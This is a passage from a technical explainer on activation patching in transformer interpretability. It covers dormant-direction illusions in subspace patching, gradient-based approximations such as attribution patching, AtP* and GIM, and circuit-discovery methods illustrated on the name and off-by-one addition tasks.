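| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. The diagonal direction combines the two. Because the two runs differ by 2 along the disconnected direction, they also differ along the diagonal, so patching the diagonal component changes the activation along the dormant direction too. The effect is largest when the diagonal mixes the two directions equally.

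A slightly larger network shows how this can look like a real mechanism. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. Only the third number carries the input to the output. When patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$, copying the first two numbers gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5, which is also the network's output for $x = 5$.

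The first two numbers correspond to an MLP that plays no part in a task, and the third corresponds to the rest of the residual stream. MLPs have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. The hidden activations still reflect information in the stream, and the matrix's output can point in almost any direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such a direction in most MLPs that sit between a component that writes some information and another that reads it.

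### The experiment on the name task

Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The answer to both is "Mary", so there is almost no gap for a patch to recover. The patch copies in the repeated name's position from the other prompt, which is wrong for the current one and should lead the name movers to "John". They measured the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model prefers "John" on average.

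They found the directions with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it produces the desired output. One direction was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and the other in the residual stream leaving layer 8, both at the final token. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

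| Patched at the final token | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
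| Only the part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that those queries ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction fits the construction fairly well. Its ignored and readable parts have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and most of the effect disappears without the ignored part. The readable part isn't completely dormant, since it removes 13.5% by itself.

A test with more dimensions gave a similar result. Patching 100 trained directions in the MLP together removed 62% of the logit difference. Splitting each direction into its readable and ignored parts and patching all 200 parts removed only 17%, even though this larger patch contains the smaller one. The effect shrank because differences in the ignored parts could no longer move the readable ones. In the residual stream, the same enlargement changed the effect only from 190% to 200%.

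In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the direction trained in the real MLP did. A random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so the effect of a trained direction isn't evidence that the MLP has learned to carry name position.

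They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a trained direction in one MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that such a patch has an equivalent edit to the MLP's weights. An edit can therefore also work through a dormant direction, which helps explain why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that doesn't store it.

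### Are directions in the residual stream safer?

The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes patches to residual-stream directions as "safer and less prone to illusions". Any earlier component that affects later computation at the final token must do so through the residual stream there, so no earlier component can send the position signal around the patch at that token, whereas the S-inhibition heads can send it around MLP 8.

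This argument doesn't rule out a misleading direction. The three-number network has no bypass around its hidden layer either, yet $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines a number that doesn't affect the output with one that is always 0. The lack of a bypass does guarantee that patching the whole site will reveal any information that passes through it.

The evidence for this residual direction is stronger than the general argument. Its effect barely falls when the researchers remove the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The S-inhibition heads, which should supply the position signal, are also the ones that write to it.

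### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks spread information over many dimensions. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that don't affect later layers, so even a direction that the model really uses can have a large component with no effect on those layers.

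Their example is the third number in the small network, which carries the input to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1 raises the output from 1 to 5 along the full direction. Patching only the readable part raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change, so the correct direction looks like an illusion by this test.

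The example depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that this part spans, which means scaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss entirely. The test still can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in the small network. That network has only one output number and so only one readable direction, which means both directions have the same readable part after rescaling and both pass. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

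Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their replication gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. A researcher who required a high success rate would have rejected the MLP direction. But a single component rarely changes an answer alone. Removing 46.7% of a typical logit difference of 3.3 lowers the odds for "Mary" from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which an experimenter could easily take as evidence that the MLP contributes to the task.

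Their criticism of the facts experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only returns the source prompt's answer. The experiment shows that such directions are easy to find, but not that a direction trained and tested on many facts would be misleading in the same way.

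The two sides still disagree about which parts of a model count as units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's three hidden numbers makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they consider a similar rotation in GPT-2 unnatural, because it would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. Neither side disputes the measurements. The random-weights control shows that a direction can work in an MLP that has learned nothing about the task, and the reply shows that a direction isn't misleading merely because part of it is ignored.

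### Cancellation inside a site

A smaller patch can also have a larger effect without any dormant direction. Suppose two heads in the same layer both respond to the input, and the model adds their outputs.

| | Head A's contribution | Head B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch head A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Patch head B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Patch both | 3 | −2 | 1 |

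If patching one head raises the logit difference by 2 and patching another head in the same layer lowers it by 2, patching the layer's whole attention output changes nothing. In the name task, heads 10.0 and 10.7 partly cancel in this way, so patching all of layer 10's attention output hides much of what each head does.

The dormant-direction example is also a case of cancellation when described with different axes. Patching $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the number that later layers read by −1, and patching $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by +1. MLP 8 could therefore contain two real position signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, because the effect doesn't depend on the MLP's learned weights and because almost exact cancellation in so many MLPs would be surprising. Their reasons are plausible, but the patching results alone can't show whether they are right.

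Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general rule that covers both cases. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target values at a site, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that site. For small changes,

$$\text{effect of } d \approx (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta), \qquad \text{effect of the whole site} \approx w\cdot\Delta$$

The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole site. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that any direction can have is

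$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

which exceeds the effect of the whole unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. If $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, patching the whole site has an effect of 1. The best direction has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207.

A training method that rewards larger effects tends to find such directions, even in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the final residual vector, directions trained in the usual way had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, the median difference between the two effects was only 3%.

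They also tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the residual streams of six smaller models. In 16,489 of them, patching a direction found by the usual training had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector. In 4,300, patching the direction had an effect although patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

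These results weaken the claim that the residual stream is safer, at least for judging the size of an effect. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that such an excess doesn't show that a direction carries the wrong information. But it does mean that a larger effect isn't better evidence that the direction is right.

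### States that no input produces

Patching part of a vector can create a value that the site never takes. In the two-dimensional example, no input gives the component the value (0, −1). Patching the whole vector avoids this problem at the site, because the patched value comes from a real run, but its combination with the rest of the target run may still be new.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching only some coordinates can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a site's natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with the source at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from source to target gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that if the natural region is almost any shape other than a box aligned with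 the coordinate axes, patching coordinates between enough pairs of values will eventually produce a value outside it. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states in practice.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless if later computation ignores how it differs from natural states, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations that the experiment didn't test. Which label applies depends on the claim being made. The MLP 8 direction is misleading as evidence that the MLP normally carries name position, but it could still be useful for controlling the model's answer.

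Grant and colleagues added a training penalty to keep patched states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the patch's success rate. In small synthetic tasks, applying the penalty only to the dimensions relevant to the behaviour also improved results on unfamiliar inputs. They present the method as a first step. A penalty on overall distance may still miss a small movement along a dormant direction, which can have a large effect.

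A measure that accounts for how much each direction normally varies is better suited to finding such movements. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the patched activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations at that component. Movement along a direction in which ordinary activations vary little gives a large $D$. The library flags values above 2, then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise.

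The first threshold, a $D$ of 2, would flag almost every activation unless the library rescales the distance. The average of $D^2$ over ordinary activations equals the number of dimensions, so a typical vector of 768 numbers has a $D$ of about 28. The second threshold can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a real one, because patching a direction that the model normally uses should also have a large effect.

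## Do gradient approximations work equally well at every site?

An exact patch takes one run of the model per site and pair of prompts, so a full sweep needs more runs as the granularity gets finer. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 180 residual vectors to patch (one per layer and position), 2,160 head outputs, 6,480 queries, keys and values, and 552,960 MLP neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate each patch's effect, and the accuracy of these estimates depends heavily on the site.

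### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the output as a linear function of each activation near its value in the target run. If $h$ is the value at a site and $Y$ is the measured output, such as the logit difference, then

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\cdot \nabla_h Y\,\big|_{\text{target run}}$$

The gradient is how fast the output changes with each number in $h$, and the difference is how far the patch would move that number. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the target prompt gives the gradients at every site. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

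Attribution patching's estimates are linear, so its estimate for a layer's attention output is exactly the sum of its estimates for that layer's heads, even when the effects measured by exact patching don't add up. It therefore can't detect an interaction between two heads in the same layer.

Sites that are equivalent under exact patching, such as the residual stream in the middle and at the end of a layer, can also get different estimates. Only the estimate for the middle uses a linear approximation of the layer's MLP. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the nonlinearity, although exact patches just before and just after it would give the same result.

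### Residual vectors and head outputs

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the name task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and of every MLP except the first. They were poor for the first MLP and the residual stream, although the residual stream estimates still showed roughly where the information moved.

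One reason is that a linear approximation works best for small changes, and patching one head's output changes the residual stream much less than replacing the whole vector does. The first MLP's output is a large part of the early stream, and Nanda suggests that later layers in GPT-2 small use it as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model's output to change linearly along the line from one token's vector to another's.

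Normalisation adds an error that remains even after the last layer, where patching the final position must give a recovery of 1. Suppose the stream is a vector of two numbers, the model rescales it to length 1, and the logit difference is the second number minus the first. The target vector is (1, 0) and the source vector is (0, 1).

| Method | Vector after normalisation | Change in logit difference |
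|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Gradient with the scale held fixed | (0, 1) | 2 |

Slightly lengthening or shortening a vector has no effect once the model rescales it, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. The estimate therefore adds the source's direction without removing the target's. Nanda suggests holding the normalisation scale fixed during the backward pass, which gives the right answer here.

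However, fixing the scale isn't a good default for small patches. If the source vector is (0.9, 0.1), the exact result is about (0.99, 0.11). The ordinary gradient gives (1, 0.1), while the fixed scale gives (0.9, 0.1), which is less accurate. Kramár and colleagues show that in this simple model, fixing the scale helps when the two vectors have the same length and, with rare exceptions, when their cosine similarity is below 0.5. It usually hurts when the vectors are close together. They expect fixing the scale to help with residual patches but did not test this on a language model.

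Experimenters also need an approximation least at the residual stream, since GPT-2 small's residual patches take only 180 runs. The number of runs becomes a problem mainly for long prompts.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found larger errors for queries and keys than Nanda had. They gave Pythia-12B a prompt about which country Barcelona is in and took the replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing. Many of the important sites that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching these exactly often changed an attention weight a great deal.

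The softmax's gradient is close to zero when a weight is close to 0 or 1. The head in the earlier worked example outputs $\text{sigmoid}(qk)\cdot v$. If $q = 2$ and $v = 1$ in both runs, and the key is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, then the clean score is 4. The sigmoid's slope there is only 0.0177, so the estimate for noising the key is $0.0177 \times 2 \times (-2) = -0.071$. In the corrupted run the score is 0 and the slope is 0.25, so the estimate for denoising the key is $0.25 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$.

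| Patch | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the softmax recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise the key | −0.482 | −0.071 | −0.482 |
| Denoise the key | 0.482 | 1.000 | 0.482 |

The noising estimate is about a seventh of the true effect, and the denoising estimate is twice the true effect. An overestimate is easy to correct with an exact patch of the site, but an underestimate is worse because it may keep the site off the list of candidates for patching.

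Value estimates don't have this problem. A head's output is linear in its values when the attention pattern is fixed, so any error must come from later layers.

The two sets of results are compatible because the error depends on whether the important heads have attention weights near 0 or 1, which varies with the model and the prompts. Nanda had listed such weights among the likely causes of failure.

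### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax and separating routes

AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, makes two changes. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention pattern exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. For a query at position $i$, the estimate becomes

$$\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

where $A'$ is the pattern produced by the source query and the target keys. For a key, the sum also runs over every position that can attend to it. Recomputing the pattern separately for each key would take time that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But replacing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, and a shortcut based on this reduces the growth to the square. Correcting all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes.

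The other change deals with cancellation between a component's direct and mediated effects. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in one can reduce the estimate of their sum to near zero. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For one of them, the direct effect was 12.2 times the size of the total effect. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, the mediated effect was −11.2 times the total, and overestimating its size by 9% would bring the estimate to zero. For another, the ratio of direct to total effect was 5.35. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different mediated routes.

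To break up such cancellations, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through one layer's outputs to zero. This removes all routes that pass through that layer. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate without layer $\ell$, a component's score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell\big|$$

This finds neglected components but doesn't measure their effects accurately. Suppose a component in a 36-layer model has a direct effect of 5.35 and an effect of −4.35 through a single later layer, so its true total effect is 1, but the ordinary estimate is zero. Only the backward pass without that later layer gives a nonzero result, so the score is 5.35/35, or 0.15, which is too low but still moves the component up the ranking.

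### Which method for which site

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran one set of tests on each head's queries, keys, values and weighted values, and another on MLP neurons. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the sites with the largest true effects and confirm them by exact patching. Attribution patching was more efficient than every alternative that didn't use gradients, including patching sites in random groups. It was only somewhat less efficient on two unrelated texts than on prompts that differed in one fact.

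The best version depended on the kind of site and on how many prompts the experiment averaged over.

| Sites | One pair of prompts | Many pairs of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the softmax recomputed |
| MLP neurons | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or windows of layers | Exact patching, where affordable | Exact patching, where affordable |

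The extra backward passes help less when many prompts are used, because a cancellation on one prompt pair often doesn't occur on another. The recommendation in the last row is cautious because the tests didn't include whole layers.

The tests used noising. When Kramár and colleagues tried denoising on the name task, AtP\* ranked sites notably less accurately, and they could not explain why. They also scored only the order of the sites and didn't measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

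### Scoring connections between positions

Gradients can also estimate the effect of patching a single connection, which matters because there are far more connections than sites. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) count an average of about 593,000 connections for one version of the name task in GPT-2 small, and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

Earlier automatic methods gave each connection one score for the whole prompt by adding its scores at every position. Positive and negative scores can then cancel, and many small scores can outweigh one large score. To measure the cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the name task's connections in GPT-2 small with and without the signs of the scores at different positions. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method on different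 sets of prompts. Adding the sizes of the scores, instead of taking the largest, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between sets of prompts.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, keeps the positions apart. Connections between positions run through attention, so the method treats a head's query, key and value inputs separately:

1. Replace one value, one key, or the query's match with one key.
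2. Recompute the head's output $h_i$ exactly, including the softmax.
3. Multiply the change in $h_i$ by the gradient of the measured output with respect to $h_i$.

A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so for keys, Haklay and colleagues' calculation is the same as in AtP\*, except that it keeps a separate score for each query position. For queries, AtP\* replaces the whole query, whereas Haklay and colleagues replace it only in its attention score with one key at a time. If the source query raised every attention score by the same amount, replacing the whole query would leave the attention pattern unchanged, but each separate replacement would still raise one weight. Adding up the query scores therefore doesn't give the effect of patching the whole query.

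Haklay and colleagues then built circuits from the highest-scoring connections, ablated everything else, and checked how often each circuit predicted the same token as the full model. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, circuits that distinguished positions matched the model about as often as circuits that didn't, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. The circuits that distinguished positions also did better on the name task in both models and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. This method tests the selected connections as a set, so an individual score could still be wrong.

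Real prompts vary in length, so Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the signed scores within each span. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span, so the choice of spans matters.

### GIM: when the exact patch is also near zero

AtP\* approximates the effect of an exact patch at one site. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) argues that the exact patch can itself understate a site's importance. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 5, 5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The first two tokens each receive 49.8% of the attention, so the output is 0.997. Removing the first token's score shifts nearly all of its weight to the second token, so the output falls only to 0.993. Removing both scores reduces the output to 0.

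The gradient is almost zero for the same reason. If $a_j$ is an attention score, $A_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k\, g_k\Big)$$

When all the tokens with substantial weight have similar values, $g_j$ is nearly equal to the weighted average, and the two terms nearly cancel. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, wouldn't help, because the exact effect of changing one score is also small.

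GIM doesn't change the forward pass, but it divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax gradient. In the example, this raises the third token's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%, which moves the weighted average away from 1 and makes the gradient for the first score several times larger. GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key. Without the halving, each factor would receive credit for the whole product.

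Edin and colleagues compared GIM with plain attribution patching, the softmax correction from AtP\*, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients taken at several points between two inputs. To test each method, they replaced the representations it ranked highest in a layer with averages and measured how much the output changed. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones. Other models showed similar patterns.

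The paper gives more detailed figures for a related problem, ranking input tokens. On a fact-checking dataset, replacing the tokens the plain gradient ranked highest lowered Llama-3.2 1B's output by an average of 39%. Fixing the scale and halving the products raised this to 60%, and adding the softmax change raised it only to 62%. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, adding the softmax change lowered the figure from 62% to 51%. Most of GIM's advantage in these two cases therefore came from the other changes. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the softmax change works by correcting for the shift in attention.

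Whether GIM is more accurate than AtP\* depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Edin and colleagues compare the two attention scores to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. They hold both soldiers responsible, although either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. An experimenter who wants to know the effect of patching one key should prefer the small estimate.

### UNPACK: tracing credit without gradients

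UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), uses neither gradients nor a second prompt. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the right answer's logit in a single run. It divides a head's credit among the tokens the head attends to, then among the earlier components that contributed to its queries, keys and values. An MLP's credit goes to its neurons, then to the components that activated them. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

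Chen and colleagues used 100 prompts from the name task to check whether UNPACK finds the connections that Wang and colleagues identified by path patching in GPT-2 small. "Found" is the share of traces in which a head of the expected type was among the 100 strongest earlier components.

| Receiver and input | Expected heads | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 |
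| S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction heads' keys | Previous-token | 98% | 3 |

The ranking leaves out layer 0, so the duplicate-token head 0.1 can't appear in it. It also considers only the input that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Otherwise, MLPs and early heads get large scores simply because so many routes pass through them, and those scores would make an unknown circuit harder to interpret.

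Tracing queries and values as well as keys makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues traced only the keys, "Mary" received the most credit of any token on 21% of prompts, compared with 97% when they traced all three. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, tracing all three ranked the right name first on every prompt. GPT-2 small was the only model in which they checked connections between heads.

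UNPACK ranks duplicate-token heads first among the heads that feed the induction heads' queries, and they appear in every trace, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through those queries using path patching. Both results can be correct, because UNPACK divides up what the model computed on one prompt, while path patching measures how the output changes when a contribution changes. A component can supply much of a query without changing where the head attends. The top-ranked component may also have only a small effect if the others have even smaller ones.

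### Checking a ranking with exact patches

A ranking is most useful for choosing which sites to patch exactly. Patching the top 100 takes 100 runs per pair of prompts and removes the false positives, but it can't reveal important sites outside the top 100.

Kramár and colleagues estimate how much such a list could have missed. They patch random subsets of the sites outside it, then compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given site with that of the subsets that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any missed site, at a chosen level of confidence. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. If sites interact in pairs, the estimate for a site is off by the sum of its interactions with the other sites, multiplied by the probability of including each site in a subset. Smaller subsets therefore reduce this error.

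Even a perfect estimate of single patches misses whatever single patches miss. In the earlier toy model of a head and its backup, the output is linear in what each head writes, so attribution patching gives the exact effect of noising either one, including zero for the backup. Joint patches can reveal the backup, and once a ranking has narrowed the search to 100 sites, running the actual patches on all 4,950 pairs is practical in a small model. But a backup that writes the same thing in both runs has an estimated effect of zero, so ranking sites by gradient alone would leave it out of those pairs.

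## Which site should an experiment use, and how is the result checked?

Each kind of site answers a different question, so the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

| Question | What to patch | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when is the information present? | The residual stream at one position, layer by layer | Results that the architecture fixes in advance; copies at other tokens |
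| Which component writes it? | The output of one head or MLP | Later components that offset or amplify the patch |
| Does a head look somewhere else, or copy something else? | Its queries and keys, or its values | Effects that appear only when both change |
| Which components pass it to which? | One connection, by path patching | Routes through MLPs that the experiment leaves free |

### Ways to search

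Most studies ask several of these questions, and the order matters. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend going from coarse to fine, starting with the residual stream, then patching single components, and finally using path patching to find out which components interact. A residual sweep takes little compute and picks up information regardless of which component wrote it. But a weak result doesn't justify skipping a layer, because patching a single residual vector can miss information that several head outputs carry together, as it did in the shape task.

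They also recommend different prompts for exploring and confirming. During exploration, the clean and corrupted prompts should differ in one narrow respect, which shows what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, the experimenter should use prompts that vary everything the circuit is meant to handle, and corrupt all the components outside it.

Another strategy is to work backwards from the output by path patching, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. Each step has a known receiver, so the search produces a chain of components and not just a list. But if the search misses one head, it also misses any earlier head that acts only through that one.

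The third option is to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which treats heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph and tests the connections between them:

1. Start at the output and work backwards, one component at a time.
2. For each connection into that component, replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run.
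3. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Continue until the search reaches the input.

The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. Unlike the logit difference, it increases whether the patch makes the right answer more or less likely, so ACDC also keeps components that work against the right answer.

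ACDC tests each connection while the ones it has already rejected stay corrupted. If two connections do the same job, it can discard one but must then keep the other. The resulting circuit works by itself but leaves out one of the two, and which one depends on the order of the search.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that ACDC rediscovered the complete circuits for the name and greater-than tasks. The original paper claims only that ACDC recovers most of the circuits researchers had found by hand.

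Newer methods either estimate each connection's effect from a single gradient or an average of several, or train a mask to select which connections to keep.

### A worked case: off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, combined the coarse-to-fine and backwards strategies. They gave Gemma 2 9B prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", which the model can continue with 7. To find out how the model adds the extra 1, they copied activations from prompts with ordinary sums ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") into runs on the off-by-one prompts. This is noising, since it removes the behaviour under study. They measured the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7.

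The first experiments were ordinary patches, swept over tokens and layers. They showed information moving from the examples to the last equals sign. Layers 35 and 38 mattered at the answers in the examples, and layers 32, 36 and 39 mattered at the last equals sign. A sweep over single heads then highlighted nine heads that later became part of the circuit. These sweeps showed roughly where to look, but not which heads passed information to which others.

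Ye and colleagues then used path patching. They started from the output and kept heads whose effect was above 2% of the gap between the two prompts.

| Receiver | Heads found | Where these heads attend |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 4 "consolidation" heads | The current token and the start-of-text token |
| Output logits | 6 "function induction" heads | From the last equals sign to the answers in the examples |
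| Values of the function induction heads | 8 "previous-token" heads | From each example's answer to the equals sign before it |

In the researchers' explanation, the previous-token heads detect that an example's answer differs from the expected sum. The function induction heads carry this information to the last equals sign and add 1 there. Because the previous-token heads act through values, they affect what the function induction heads copy.

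When Ye and colleagues corrupted all six function induction heads together, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Corrupting six random heads made little difference.

They also added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally continue with 3. Single heads supplied only parts of the rule. Head 39.7, for example, favoured the next number, while head 32.1 favoured every larger digit. The combined outputs of nine heads (the six plus three weaker ones) favoured the next number. Patching heads one at a time would have shown that each head matters, but not that their combined outputs add 1.

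The complete circuit of 18 heads was less successful, preserving 78.4% of the gap between the two prompts when every other head was corrupted. Adding six more heads raised this to 89%, and three of those six had direct effects below 1%. A cut-off based on each head's direct effect can therefore exclude heads that matter in combination with others. The 89% may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the extra heads using the same score.

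The choice of site also limits what the result can explain. The early sweeps showed that MLPs mattered at some positions, but the circuit contains only attention heads. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads may deliver the instruction to add 1 and that later layers, including MLPs, help carry it out.

### Checking with groups and controls

Off-by-one addition shows why experimenters should patch groups of components as well as single ones. They also need to know how much effect a patch of the same size would have elsewhere in the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* includes several controls for this.

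The prompts in that study contain three-token patterns that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB, and the models must complete a new one. They rely mainly on three groups of heads. Abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, induction heads apply the rule to the variables, and retrieval heads turn the result back into a token. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on ABA when its prompt contains one example and activations are patched in from a run with ten.

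| Heads patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| Abstraction heads | 19.5% |
| Induction heads | 70.5% |
| Induction heads, from a source prompt with different tokens | 54.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0% |
| All three groups | 87.5% |
| The same number of random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% |

The separate gains sum to 107.5 percentage points, but patching all three groups together gains only 71. Some overlap is expected, because the retrieval heads in the source run have already read the induction heads' output.

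Patching random heads is a better baseline than no patch. It lowered accuracy by 7.5 points here but raised it by 7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, so a small gain from patching a chosen group could be a side effect of patching in general. A stricter control also takes the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

The mismatched source prompt tests what the patch carries. It follows the same rule as the target but shares no tokens with it, so it can't supply the right token. It still produced 69% of the gain from the matched prompt. This means much of what the induction heads carry doesn't depend on the particular tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two prompts worked equally well.

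Another control uses sources that should lead to opposite answers, because general damage to the model could not make its answer follow the source in both cases. With no examples in the target prompt, patching from an ABA run made Gemma give the ABA answer in 56% of cases, and patching from an ABB run made it give the ABB answer in 72.5%.

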